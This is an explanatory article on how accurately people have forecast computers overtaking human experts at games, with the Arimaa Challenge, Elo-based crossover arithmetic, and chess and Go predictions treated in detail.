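# Why people overestimate how quickly computers will overtake human experts, and when they underestimate it

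## What does it mean to overestimate how quickly computers will overtake experts?

Overestimating how quickly computers will overtake human experts is a proposed forecasting error. The cases come mostly from games such as chess and Go, where programs start out weaker than the best people and gain on them over years or decades, but the same reasoning applies to professional and scientific work. A forecaster extends the programs' past progress forward and predicts the year when they will reach the level of today's experts. If the experts improve in the meantime, that year is too early, because the programs will have to beat stronger experts than today's.

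The chess statistician Jeff Sonas (2003) doubted that computers would soon pull ahead of the strongest grandmasters (players with the highest title in chess), even though computers already held their own against them and were getting stronger every year. He argued in the second part of *Man vs Machine*, his series on the chess news site ChessBase, that human players were improving too, so the outcome depended on which side could improve faster.

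We can find out whether forecasters overestimate how quickly computers will overtake experts more often than they underestimate it by comparing past forecasts with what happened, taking care to establish what each forecast predicted.

### Four events that forecasts confuse

"Computers will beat the experts" can mean at least four things, which in chess happened years apart. One is winning a single game. IBM's chess machine, Deep Blue, won the opening game of its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, but lost the match 4–2. Another is winning a match, which an improved Deep Blue did in May 1997, beating Kasparov 3½–2½. Computers were still not reliably stronger six years later, when Sonas found the top programs and the top twenty grandmasters evenly matched, and neither side had won a match in five years. Computers became reliably superior around 2005 and 2006,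 when programs on ordinary desktop computers won matches decisively, the last of them against the world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

The remaining event, the replacement of people, has not happened in chess. As Prospect's *Escaping checkmate* points out, a phone app can now outclass top grandmasters, yet human chess has survived. In paid work, replacement also depends on cost. A program that outperforms people is no practical substitute for them if running it costs several times as much as hiring someone. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about claims of "super-human performance".

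The crossover is the date after which the best programs reliably beat the best humans at a task. Confusing it with an earlier event can make an accurate forecast look wrong, or make a forecast that was too early look too late, and vice versa. Suppose someone in 1990 had predicted that a computer would "beat the world champion" in 1998. That forecast was two years too late for the first game win, one year too late for the match win, and seven or eight years too early for the crossover.

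No single adjustment corrects for this, because the time between skill levels differs from game to game. Katja Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, found that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to surpassing Kasparov, while backgammon programs took about two. The last steps in Go came close together. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. It beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, in May 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

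Some video game programs have won headline matches against professionals while clearly falling short of reliable superiority. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa, in private matches, then lost a live match to MaNa. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, by the research group AI Impacts, adds that beating MaNa, who seems to have placed 13th on that year's circuit, did not imply that AlphaStar was the stronger player in general. OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 beat the world champions in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of its competitive games during four days of open play, but one human team beat it ten times in a row. A win rate against all comers is weak evidence of how a program would do against the best opponents, and the ten straight losses suggest a weakness that other teams could have learned to exploit.

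Some organisers avoid the ambiguity by defining beforehand what counts as overtaking experts. The Arimaa Challenge, for example, required a program to defeat three selected players over at least three games each.

### Can the comparison be fair?

Even a precisely named event leaves the conditions of play open. Canaan and colleagues list seven respects in which a contest between a person and a program can be unequal:

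- Input: whether both sides get the same information. OpenAI's Dota 2 program received the health and attack value of every unit in sight at once, while a person has to click on the units one by one.
- Output: whether both have the same actions available, at the same speed and precision.
- Experience: how long each has spent playing the game.
- Knowledge: what each can draw on that others compiled, such as a book of opening moves.
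- Compute: processing power, for which there is no good common unit. Energy use, neuron counts and positions searched all run into trouble.
- Psychology: fear, fatigue and nerves, which affect only the human.
- Common sense: knowledge from outside the game, for example that coins are worth collecting and fire is worth avoiding. Here people had the advantage.

They argue that no repair removes all seven. One could bar the program from using look-up tables and searching through future positions, but the same objection applies to any calculation, so in the end no machine result would count as mastery. One could instead give the human the same aids, but taken far enough, that leads to a match in which a single algorithm chooses the moves for both players. A completely fair opponent would in effect have to be a human, with a human body and history.

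They criticise inferring human-level intelligence from a game result, but they do not dismiss the results themselves. They also notice a double standard. In contests between people, organisers regulate input and output, for instance with weight classes, but count deeper calculation or steadier nerves as skill.

We can date a crossover without a completely fair contest, as long as we state the conditions. These matter most when the two sides are close. Before AlphaStar lost a live game, its developers had changed it so that it had to move a camera around the map, much as a person does. One game can't show that the change decided the result, but the example shows how a crossover date can depend on the interface. AI Impacts makes the same point about speed, since AlphaStar compares less favourably with people if it isn't allowed to issue commands faster than they can. StarCraft could therefore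 have two defensible crossover dates, one with a speed limit and one without.

### Two senses of "new domain"

People often make these forecasts about a "new domain", which can mean one that is new to programmers or one that is new to people in general. Chess was new to programmers in the 1950s, but its experts already had generations of theory to draw on. The human frontier, meaning the performance of the best living experts, was therefore high, and the first programs started far below it. When the game itself is new, even the experts play much worse than they eventually will. A program can match them quickly, and the experts can then improve quickly.

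Juhnke (2014), in *Computer-resistant chess variants*, describes this happening in Arimaa, where an engine matched the best players within months and people then found strategies that put them back in front. Editors on Wikipedia's *Talk:Computer Arimaa* disagreed about whether a game's newness handicaps people or programs more. One argued that people learn a new game fast, by seeing patterns, while programs improve only through the slow work of programmers. Juhnke replied that programmers can reuse search techniques from older games, whereas players must work out the strategy afresh. With one game as the main evidence, neither side could settle the question. Even so, a program's early success against people who are still learning the game is a poor basis for extrapolation.

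### Putting both sides on one scale

A forecaster needs a common measure to compare the two rates of improvement. Chess has the Elo rating, a number for playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. The builders of Deep Blue and earlier chess machines had few chances to test them against champions, so they had to forecast their machines' strength on the human scale, as Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

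If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. (Regan writes the formula with powers of e and a scaling factor of (ln 10)/400, which comes to the same thing.) Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, and a lead of 200 about 0.76. For a lead of 300, 10^(−0.75) is about 0.178, and 1/1.178 is about 0.85. The stronger player should therefore take about 85 points out of 100 games, which could mean 85 wins and 15 losses, or 70 wins and 30 draws. The official conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), has the same value, 0.85, for differences from 291 to 302 points.

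The ratings compare players within one pool and do not measure absolute skill. Regan notes that stronger players tend to score slightly less than the formula predicts, though he considers the system reasonably reliable for projections. A bigger problem here is that if all the humans in a pool improve equally, their scores against each other stay the same, and so do their ratings. Sonas gave this as the reason human progress is so hard to measure.

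### The crossover formula

Let the machine gain m points a year and the best humans h points a year. After t years the gap between them has shrunk by (m − h) × t, so the machine draws level after

years = gap/(m − h)

The difference m − h is the closing rate. Take a gap of 300 points, which is roughly the lead that Sonas credited to top grandmasters a decade before he wrote, and a machine that gains 60 points a year:

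| Human gain per year (h) | Closing rate (m − h) | Years until level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | 0 | never |

A forecaster who assumes that experts don't improve will predict "five years" in every row. The true wait is m/(m − h) times as long. When h is 6 points a year, the error is about half a year, which hardly matters. The error becomes enormous only when h is close to m, so some improvement among experts is not enough to make the bias serious.

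When the machine's rating equals the experts', each side's expected score is half the points, so the machine has not yet overtaken them. Someone who takes "reliably beat" to mean a lead of 200 rating points has to add 200 to the gap. Reaching that lead would then take the machine a little over eight years if the experts don't improve, and nearly seventeen if they gain 30 rating points a year.

Sonas analyzed 742 games played over fifteen years between leading programs and rated humans, and found that the programs' performance rating had risen by roughly 30 points a year. Because the human opponents were also improving, he took this figure to be how much faster computers were improving than people. A forecaster could easily subtract human progress from it again, which would give too late a date for computers to overtake experts.

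Sonas split the programs' opponents at a rating of 2550, which roughly marked off the top 200 players in the world, and found that the programs' recent gains had come against the weaker group. Against the stronger group, they were doing no better than three years earlier. The rate at which programs catch up with players in general can therefore be quite wrong for the best players. The rate can also change over time. By Sonas's account, the programs closed the 300-point gap within about five years and then gained no further ground on humans for another five. This was partly because people had learned how to play against them faster than expected, according to ChessBase's *What does the future hold for grandmasters against computers?*, the third part of the series. A new technique or a large new investment can also raise m suddenly.

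### The two errors, and what would show a bias

A too-early error is a forecast that puts the crossover before it happens, and a too-late error is one that puts it after. The name of the bias, "overestimating how quickly computers will overtake experts", describes only the too-early error, because a too-late error underestimates how quickly they will.

Forecasts that computers would overtake experts later than they did are easy to find. Many experts had not expected AI to master Go within the next decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), published in the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In chess, Sonas thought that computers and grandmasters might well still be deadlocked in ten years, but programs won decisively within three. He hedged, so his forecast was not clearly wrong, but it shows that a person can pay close attention to human improvement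 and still predict too late a date.

Showing that forecasts tend to be too early or too late requires a whole set of them, collected before the outcomes are known. A few memorable misses are not enough, because people retell the embarrassing forecasts and forget the ones that were about right. Each forecast needs a named event, stated conditions and a date that the forecaster thought equally likely to be too early or too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports the results for a set of milestones that AI experts forecast in 2016, such as writing a high-school history essay. Six of the forecasts were too early and six were too late.

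That is evidence against a large bias among those experts, though twelve forecasts are too few to rule out a moderate one. If both errors were equally likely and the forecasts were independent, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time, and one at least as uneven as ten to two about 4%. The forecasts probably aren't independent, though, because one new technique can allow computers to reach several milestones at once.

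A forecast that computers will overtake experts in 2040 can be counted as too late as soon as they do so before then, but it can't be counted as too early until 2040 has passed. Including forecasts whose dates are still in the future therefore biases the count towards too-late errors, and it is cleaner to score only forecasts whose dates have passed.

Even if a clear majority of the wrong forecasts were too early, that would not show why. The forecasters might have forgotten that experts improve, expected too much of the machines, or mistaken a machine's first win for the point at which machines overtake experts. If the cause was forgetting that experts improve, the errors should be largest where human performance was rising nearly as fast as the machine's, and should almost disappear where human performance stood still.

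## What happened in Arimaa, a game designed to be hard for computers?

Arimaa is a board game that the computer engineer Omar Syed and his son Aamir designed to be fun for people and hard for computers. People have both overestimated and underestimated how quickly computers would beat its top players. In 2003 an experienced game programmer thought he could write a program that would do so almost at once, but no program did until 2015. As late as 2010, a Wikipedia editor predicted that it would take another 50 years.

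### The game and the prize

Syed began designing Arimaa after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. He explained in *Humans Regain Victory in Man vs. Machine Match* (2004), a press release from the International Computer Games Association, that he and his son wanted to show that people could still beat a computer at a game played with an ordinary chess set.

Each side has sixteen pieces, which from strongest to weakest are one elephant, one camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits. The players first arrange their pieces however they like on their own two back rows. Each turn, a player takes up to four steps, using one piece or several. A step moves a piece one square forwards, backwards or sideways, but rabbits can't step backwards. A piece can push or pull a weaker enemy piece next to it, which uses two steps. A player can't move a piece that is next to a stronger enemy piece unless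 a friendly piece is also next to it. Four squares are traps, and a piece on a trap is removed from the board unless a friendly piece is next to it. A player wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board.

Some of these rules take away advantages that programs have in chess. The programmer David Fotland (2006) points out in *Building a World-Champion Arimaa Program* that the free starting position makes a book of openings impractical, and that databases of solved endgames are no use because games end with most of the pieces still on the board. The four-step turn also gives a player about 17,000 different moves to choose from on average, compared with about 35 in chess.

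In November 2002 Syed announced a prize of $10,000 for the first program to beat a chosen human player in an official match before 2020. The program had to run on an ordinary computer costing less than about $1,000. According to the Arimaa site's rules for the first match, the prize was meant to reward better software, because faster hardware was "almost guaranteed" to arrive anyway. Syed thought a home computer of 2004 was already fast enough to win with the right program. He set a deadline because he expected faster hardware alone would eventually be enough to win.

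Syed (2015) later described the target as the top human player, but the rules were looser and let the Syeds pick the defender. After the second match, partly to take the pressure off a single volunteer, he began requiring a program to win at least two games out of three against each of three people.

### A program takes the lead and loses it

In January 2003 Syed suggested to Fotland, in writing, that he write an Arimaa program. Fotland had already written a world-champion Go program. He judged Arimaa harder for computers than chess but much easier than Go. He thought he could win the prize because the game was new and people were "not very good at it yet". He started in February, building on an old chess program of his own. By May his program, Bomb, had the highest rating of any player on the Arimaa website, human or computer.

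Fotland then stopped work for the summer. When he came back in September, several people had overtaken Bomb. They had discovered new strategic ideas and had stopped blundering pieces away. He worked on the program until the end of December but couldn't catch up.

Fotland left the May version of Bomb running on the site under another name, so we can roughly compare the machine's progress with the humans'. In May, nobody had a higher rating than that version. About a year later, when he wrote his paper, it was about 225 rating points below the current Bomb, which was 125 points below the best human. The best player's lead over the May version was therefore about 350 points, which gives an expected score of about 88 out of 100 games. In the crossover formula, the machine's gain for the year was about 225 points and the human gain was at least 350, so Bomb fell behind even though it was improving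 quickly.

Some of those 350 points may reflect practice against Bomb, which stayed on the site for anyone to play. Fotland's account suggests that people learned how to play against Bomb as well as how to play Arimaa. At first, even weak players could beat the program by sacrificing pieces to force a rabbit through to the far side. Fotland responded with about 700 lines of code that work out how many steps each rabbit needs to get there. With this code, the program found every forced win in 50 test positions from real games, taking 1.2 seconds on average. Without it, the program found 21, even with ten minutes for each position.

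Strong players complained that Bomb now defended tenaciously, then changed their approach. They immobilised its pieces, won material slowly and didn't try to reach the far side until they were well ahead. One of their targets was the camel. A player who drags the enemy camel next to a trap can hold it hostage, because its owner has to keep the elephant nearby to protect it. The other side then has the strongest free piece on the rest of the board. Fotland adjusted the program so that strong players could no longer pull its camel across in the opening, but he didn't regard this as a general solution. Soon after the first official match, players found a way to shut in the elephant permanently by giving up one piece.

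Syed himself defended the prize in that match, in February 2004. He won all eight games, including the last, in which he gave the program an extra piece. The ICGA's *Arimaa Computer Championship Challenge 2004* lists games of 38 to 96 moves, with an average of about 55, compared with 30 to 40 for a typical game. Fotland said none of Syed's wins was easy.

Fotland's forecast was too early because he wrongly expected the human players to stay weak long enough for him to win. We know of the forecast only from what he wrote after he had lost. Still, he came close to being right. Karl Juhnke, who won the human world championship in 2005 and 2008, later argued on Wikipedia's talk page that Syed might well have lost if he had played the match ten months earlier. A program would then have won the prize within a year of its announcement, and people would probably remember Arimaa as a game that computers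 mastered immediately. Even so, the crossover would not have happened in 2003, since several people were ahead of the program again by September.

### Twelve years of matches

The table gives the official results from the Arimaa site. Defenders sometimes started a game without one of their pieces, to make it more interesting or to help the program, so the last column counts only the program's wins in games without a handicap.

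| Year | Program | Games won by humans – program | Program's wins without a handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bomb | 8–0 | 0 |
| 2005 | Bomb | 7–1 | 1 |
| 2006 | Bomb | 8–1 | 0 |
| 2007 | Bomb | 8–1 | 1 |
| 2008 | Bomb | 9–0 | 0 |
| 2009 | Clueless | 7–2 | 1 |
| 2010 | Marwin | 6–3 | 2 |
| 2011 | Marwin | 8–1 | 0 |
| 2012 | Briareus | 6–3 | 3 |
| 2013 | Marwin | 8–1 | 1 |
| 2014 | Ziltoid | 7–2 | 2 |
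| 2015 | Sharp | 2–7 | 7 |

In games without a handicap, programs won 2 out of 37 from 2004 to 2008 and 9 out of 47 from 2009 to 2014. That suggests some progress, although the numbers are small and it is hard to see a trend within the second period. Anyone who had only these scores in 2014 would have had little reason to expect a computer win the next year.

The scores are a poor measure of progress, though, because the defenders changed. All three of Briareus's wins in 2012 came against one person, who ranked fifth in the world. One of Ziltoid's two wins in 2014 came against a specialist in beating computers who had played too few games against people to have a reliable ranking. The programs also improved more than the table suggests. *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* (Wu, 2015) describes steady gains after 2009, with the computer title passing back and forth between several programs.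 If human players were improving at about the same rate, the match scores would have stayed about the same.

### Bomb as a fixed yardstick

Human progress is hard to measure when everyone improves together, but for a few years Arimaa players faced a program that barely changed. Fotland stopped working on Bomb after 2005, but no other program took the computer title from it until 2009, so much the same program faced the best humans in 2006, 2007 and 2008. Fotland (2015) recalls that Bomb won the first five computer championships and lost the contest against humans five times in a row.

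Bomb had a rating of 1906 when it played Frank Heinemann in February 2005, according to the ICGA's *Arimaa Computer Championship and Challenge 2005*. Heinemann, the 2004 world champion, ranked fifth by then. He won the match 7–1 without giving any handicap.

In 2006 Paul Mertens, also ranked fifth, won two ordinary games against Bomb, then played the third without his camel and lost. A year later Juhnke, ranked first, played one game without a dog, one without a horse and one without a camel, and won all three. These were large handicaps. In Bomb's scoring of positions, a dog was worth 3 points, a horse 6 and a camel 11, while the first rabbit lost was worth only 1. In 2008 the organisers brought in players ranked 20th and 24th, who won all three of their games.

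Syed ranked first when he beat Bomb in 2004. Four years later he was still beating it, but he had fallen to 24th. He may have been playing less, so his fall doesn't reliably show how much other players had improved. But it fits with the handicap games, which suggest that the best players of 2007 were much stronger than those of 2005.

It is hard to say how far ahead, because Bomb's results are an imperfect measure. The program stayed much the same, but the organisers chose a current computer for each year's match. The same program can look further ahead on a faster machine, so Bomb was probably getting a little stronger, which would mean its results understate how much people had improved. Other factors would make the results overstate it. Players had had four years to study Bomb's habits by 2007, and some of what they learned would have been useless against any other opponent. The results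 also came from different players, Mertens and Juhnke, and the gap between the fifth-ranked player and the first could explain part of the difference.

Bomb's long run as computer champion also shows how few people were developing Arimaa programs. In 2003 one programmer produced the strongest player in the world in about three months, and the computers stopped improving when he took the summer off. After he gave up the game, the computer champion hardly changed for three years. In any of these periods, the rate of improvement a forecaster would have measured depended largely on how much time one man spent on the game.

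### Fifty years

In March 2010 an editor called Mschribr started an argument on the talk page of Wikipedia's Arimaa article, which stated that the game was harder for computers than chess. Mschribr thought this was unproven, since thousands of programmers had worked on chess over some 40 years, while perhaps 20 had worked on Arimaa, for less than eight years. The editor argued that people won because hardly anyone had tried to write a good program, and that the number of possible moves had little to do with it. Mschribr expected a computer to take 50 years to win the Challenge, because a new game would need new techniques.

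Juhnke, who edited as Fritzlein, agreed that Arimaa programs were worse than they would have been with a larger and older community of programmers, but pointed out that the human players were also much weaker than they might have been. Chess had been around for centuries and had millions of players, while the best Arimaa players had studied their game for a few years and had only each other to learn from. The only way to judge an Arimaa program was to compare it with these players, so if the two handicaps were about equal, they cancelled out. Computers were beating the best humans at chess and losing badly to the best humans at Arimaa, so Arimaa itself must be harder for them.

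He thought even this was generous to chess. Syed had promoted Arimaa as a challenge for artificial intelligence, so it had probably attracted more programmers per player than chess had. A programmer could win $10,000, while the human world championship that year paid $225.

Mschribr fell back on the claim that people learn a new game faster than programmers can improve their programs. Juhnke replied with the story of Bomb and asked for a modern game in which people had taken the early lead instead, but Mschribr didn't supply one.

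Juhnke's argument is a good reply to the claim that Arimaa only looked hard, but it is much less useful for predicting when computers would win. The handicaps on the human and computer sides can be equal at one time but shrink at different speeds. In a small community, one talented newcomer on either side can also change the balance more easily.

Juhnke doesn't seem to have expected a computer win soon either. In 2010 he wrote that he could beat the top four programs simultaneously, using a quarter of their thinking time. He had once beaten the top eight that way, and he noted that the gap had narrowed since. But in April 2011, although programs had won five games in the previous two Challenges, he called the contest "increasingly hopeless for the developers". He gave no date, so we can't score this as a forecast. The organisers were also vague, writing on the Arimaa site at some point before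 2015 that they were confident people would stay ahead "for years to come".

Mschribr's predicted date was about 45 years too late. In 2011 he added that even Toby Hudson, rated nearly 500 points below the world champion, could probably beat any custom-built supercomputer until 2020. Four years later the top-ranked player in the world lost to a program on an ordinary computer. These were the opinions of one anonymous editor, so we can't tell from them how common this error was. Mschribr assumed that computers would need about as long to win at Arimaa as they had needed at chess. He expected that borrowing some ideas from chess would save Arimaa programmers only a little time.

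### How Sharp improved

David Wu wrote Sharp, the program that won. He had studied Arimaa for his undergraduate thesis at Harvard, in which he observed that the game had so far succeeded in being difficult for computers (Wu, 2011). Sharp first won the computer championship in 2011.

Sharp works in the same basic way as Bomb and the strong chess programs. It searches a tree of possible moves, and when it can look no further ahead, it scores the position with a formula called an evaluation function. Both parts were difficult in Arimaa, because there were too many moves to search and it was hard to judge positions in which no captures were coming and the players were slowly manoeuvring for advantage.

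A program that examines good moves first can skip much of the rest of the tree, so Wu needed a quick way to find the good ones among 17,000. In 2011 he trained a statistical model on several thousand games between strong players. The model describes each move by its features, such as capturing a horse or defending a particular trap, and gives each feature a strength. Multiplying the strengths of a move's features gives a total S for the move, and the model estimates that

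probability that an expert plays move j = S_j/(S_1 + S_2 + … + S_n)

If a position had only three legal moves, with totals of 6, 3 and 1, the model would give them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. In real positions, the move an expert had played was in the top 1% of the model's list more than 80% of the time, and in the top 20% more than 99% of the time. This showed that a program could safely ignore most moves. But the model took about a tenth of a second to rank the moves in one position. That was fast enough for the position on the board, but too slow for the huge number of positions Sharp had to consider further ahead.

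Wu solved the problem in two stages. Until 2014, Sharp searched one step at a time. If a promising four-step move turned out badly, the program still had to go through all the other moves that began with the same step before it could try a different first step. Wu changed the search so that it could consider complete moves alongside individual steps. This made searches nine steps deep about 20% faster and sped up deeper searches even more.

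For 2015 he wrote a set of routines that produce likely good moves directly, without listing and ranking every legal move. One routine finds ways to push an enemy piece that stands beside a trap, and another finds ways to rescue a threatened piece. He developed them by comparing Sharp's choices with those of experts. Whenever an expert's move scored much better than anything the routines had produced, he looked for the kind of move they were missing and wrote a routine for it. The finished set produced only about 3% of the legal moves, but captured about 97% of what an expert's move gained over doing nothing. Adding it immediately raised Sharp's rating by 80 Elo points. Sharp could now examine the remaining moves much less deeply, a standard technique in chess that nobody was known to have made work in Arimaa.

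Wu improved the evaluation function by hand, testing each change over hundreds or thousands of games between versions of the program. The largest gain, nearly 80 points, came from having Sharp place its pieces near the enemy pieces they could dominate most efficiently, such as its camel near enemy horses and its horses near enemy dogs. A penalty for crowding strong pieces together on one side of the board added about 35 points.

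Another 15 came from fixing a weakness that people had used to steal lost games. They would sacrifice material to start a sudden attack with a rabbit, and programs would take the material and ignore the attack. Wu had Sharp estimate the chance g that Gold's attack wins quickly, the chance s that Silver's does, and the chance p that Gold wins if neither attack succeeds. Gold's overall chance is then

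g + p × (1 − g − s)

Suppose Gold is far ahead, with p = 0.9, and has no attack of its own, but Silver's attack has a 30% chance of working. Gold's overall chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. A program that just added up the material would still score the position as an easy win for Gold.

The four gains Wu measured for 2015 add up to about 210 points, roughly half of that year's improvement. Much of the rest came from small refinements and faster code. There was no single breakthrough of the kind Syed had hoped to encourage, and most of the framework came from chess.

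Sharp also depended on the progress of human players. Wu trained his first model on their games and compared his new routines with their moves. Players had known for years that a piece's position relative to enemy pieces mattered, and an anonymous member of the Arimaa forum had worked out the formula Sharp used to value material. As people improved at Arimaa, they raised the level a program had to reach, but they also gave programmers better games and clearer ideas to work with. Some of the human improvement probably contributed to the machine's improvement a few years later, though the crossover formula treats the two rates as separate numbers.

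### Unexpected, but not entirely surprising

In the 2015 Challenge, Sharp faced Mathew Brown, Jean Daligault and Lev Ruchka, who ranked first, fourth and thirteenth. It won the first six games, which decided all three contests by 18 April, and finished with seven wins and two losses.

Wu called the result unexpected and thought it had probably required some luck. In retrospect, he wrote, it was "not entirely surprising", because he knew how much the program had improved. In fast games against its own earlier versions, Sharp had gained at least 200 Elo points before the 2014 competition and about 400 more before the 2015 one. By the formula in the previous section, the new version should score about 97% against the version from two years earlier.

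Gains against earlier versions of the same program can exaggerate progress against anyone else, and here they did. Wu also lists the ratings that successive versions of Sharp had on the Arimaa site at tournament speed:

| Version | Rating on the site | Gain on the site | Gain against the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2117 | | |
| 2014 | 2172 | 55 | about 200 |
| 2015 | 2487 | 315 | about 400 |

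The 200 points that Wu measured for 2014 almost vanished against other opponents. Most of the next 400 did not.

An outsider who extended the trend would have predicted that Sharp would overtake people much later than it did. The 2010 version of Sharp had a rating of 2035, and the program gained about 34 points a year up to 2014. Daligault, as world champion in 2011, had a rating of 2659, 487 points above the 2014 version. At 34 points a year, Sharp would have needed another 14 years to draw level, even if people had stopped improving. The crossover formula was meant to correct the opposite mistake, predicting too early a date, so a forecaster who remembered to add human improvement would have been even further off.

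Outsiders got some warning at the start of 2015. The year before, Sharp had scored 6–6 against its two strongest rivals, but now it beat the second- and third-placed programs 13–0. It also lost only two of about 30 games against people in the screening round, just before the Challenge.

### Have computers overtaken people at Arimaa?

Sharp won the 2015 match, but that alone doesn't establish that computers had overtaken human experts. If Sharp and its opponents had been equally strong, it would have had about a 9% chance of winning at least seven of nine games. It scored 4–2 against the two highest-ranked defenders. Its rating on the site that July was below the one Daligault had held in 2011, although ratings for programs and people may not be perfectly comparable.

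Wu thought that Sharp was at least close to the level of the top players and might already be stronger, but that it was not yet "unambiguously dominant". That summer Sharp, with some human help, began an exhibition game against a team that included many of the best players, with a week for each move. Wu expected the team to have the advantage, but he also placed Arimaa among the games in which computers are the strongest players.

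People had needed only a few months to catch up with Bomb in 2003, and they might have found weaknesses in Sharp too. We can't tell from later matches whether they did, because the Challenge and the computer championship both ended in 2015. Wu listed many improvements that he hadn't tried yet, and computers have become much faster since then. After the program AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, Syed offered another $10,000 for an Arimaa program that learned the same way and could beat Sharp over ten games. Nobody has claimed it. A serious effort today would very likely produce a program far beyond any human player, but the Arimaa record only supports dating the crossover to 2015 or later.

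After the Challenge, Lewis, a former British under-21 chess champion who had written about Arimaa for chess players, asked whether the game still had a reason to exist. People have kept playing it and have held the human world championship every year since, most recently in 2026.

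## How accurate were forecasts about chess, Go and other games?

The most famous forecast about chess was decades too early. The best-known forecasts about Go were too late, one of them by about 80 years. For other games, some forecasts were too early, some were too late, and a few were almost right. Most of these forecasts were about a particular event, such as a match win, rather than the point when computers would overtake human experts.

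### Chess

In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted that a digital computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* quotes this as the first in a list of ten-year forecasts. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reports that they also expected machines to handle the whole range of problems that people can, in a "visible future".

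Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, so the forecast, with its 1967 deadline, was 30 years too early for that event and nearly 40 years too early for the crossover. Improvement among human players explains almost none of the error. In 1974, the best programs had ratings just above 1600, while most grandmasters had 2500 or more, according to *The intelligent gamer*, by the chess master David Levy (1984). Those programs would also have lost to the champion of 1957. *ComputerChess History*, a University of Alberta page, attributes the failure to researchers who grossly underestimated how hard it would be to model human thought.

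In 1968, when Levy was Scottish chess champion, he bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. That was more than half a year's salary, he recalled in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* (2016). He won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, which ran on a mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He won a second bet, for another five years, by beating Cray Blitz in 1984. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

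McCarthy and Michie may have bet only to encourage programmers, but if they thought they would probably win, they were about eleven years too early. Levy was right, but his forecast was weak, since he would have won the bet whether computers took eleven years to beat him or fifty.

By the 1980s, chess programs had been improving steadily enough for a forecaster to extrapolate. Levy put the best programs' ratings at just above 1600 in 1974, around 1850 in 1978 and 2203 in September 1983, a gain of about 67 points a year. At that rate, programs would have reached Bobby Fischer's rating at retirement, 2780, by 1992, five years before Deep Blue's match win and at least thirteen before the crossover.

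This extrapolation leaves out human progress, but most of its error came from assuming that programs would keep improving at the same rate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) cites a Swedish rating list on which the top program reached 2902 in 2006, passing Kasparov's record of 2851. The ratings come from different pools, so we can compare them only roughly, but they suggest that programs gained about 30 points a year after 1983, less than half the earlier rate. If programs had kept gaining 67 points a year, the best humans would have had to improve by about 40 points a year for 22 years to delay the crossover until 2005. Their ratings rose by only about 70 points in total. Ratings may not show improvement shared by all players, but that improvement would have to be enormous to account for the whole delay.

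Levy published his own estimate in a 1986 article, *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* By his 2016 account, he named 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning world champion, which is when it happened. But a 1993 summary of *How Computers Play Chess*, a 1991 book by Levy and Monty Newborn, reports that his 1986 extrapolation pointed to world-champion strength in 1994. He may have worked out more than one date, for different events or by different methods. Even 1997 was eight or nine years before computers overtook the best human players.

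Some strong players, however, underestimated Deep Blue just before its 1997 match against Kasparov. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admitted in Simon and Seirawan's *The implications of deep blue vs kasparov* (1997) that he had expected Kasparov to win easily. Another grandmaster, in a book excerpt on the Chess Tigers site, recalls being sure that Kasparov would win both of his matches against Deep Blue, and remains convinced that Kasparov was the stronger player in 1997. That may well be true, since computers overtook the best human players later.

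Levy's 1984 article ended with four forecasts for 1994, covering several games:

- A program would have won a tournament game against a grandmaster. This was right, with several years to spare.
- A program would play bridge as well as a strong club player. This was probably too early. Bob Hamman, a frequent world champion, joked that the commercial bridge programs would have to improve to be hopeless, and no program had a notable result against top players until 1998.
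- No program would play Go above beginner level. This was too late if AI Impacts is right that programs had passed human beginners by 1987.
- Fewer than 1% of personal computer owners would be able to beat the best home programs at their favourite game of skill. There is no obvious way to check this one.

So the same person, writing on the same day, probably overestimated computers at one game and underestimated them at another.

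### Go

In 1997 the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a New York Times writer that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later. Hut later told the writer that he had been "way off", in an article reprinted by the Deccan Herald.

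Some computer Go specialists were nearly as pessimistic as Hut, who was not one himself. In 2001 Martin Müller, who wrote the Go program Explorer, expected programs to take many decades to reach world-championship strength. A few years later Roy Laird, chairman of the American Go Association, doubted that computers would ever match people. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* quotes him calling Go "the last refuge of human intelligence".

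Levy made two forecasts about Go. He correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. After that he told "anyone who would listen" that a program would reach world-champion level in about 2035. He gave two reasons in the HuffPost UK article. The first was that Go has many more possible moves than chess, with 361 at the start of a game compared with 20. The second was that Go experts often can't explain why one position is better than another. They say that one side has "better shape", which other strong players understand but programmers can't turn into code. Levy saw no way for programmers to make rapid progress without getting this knowledge from the experts.

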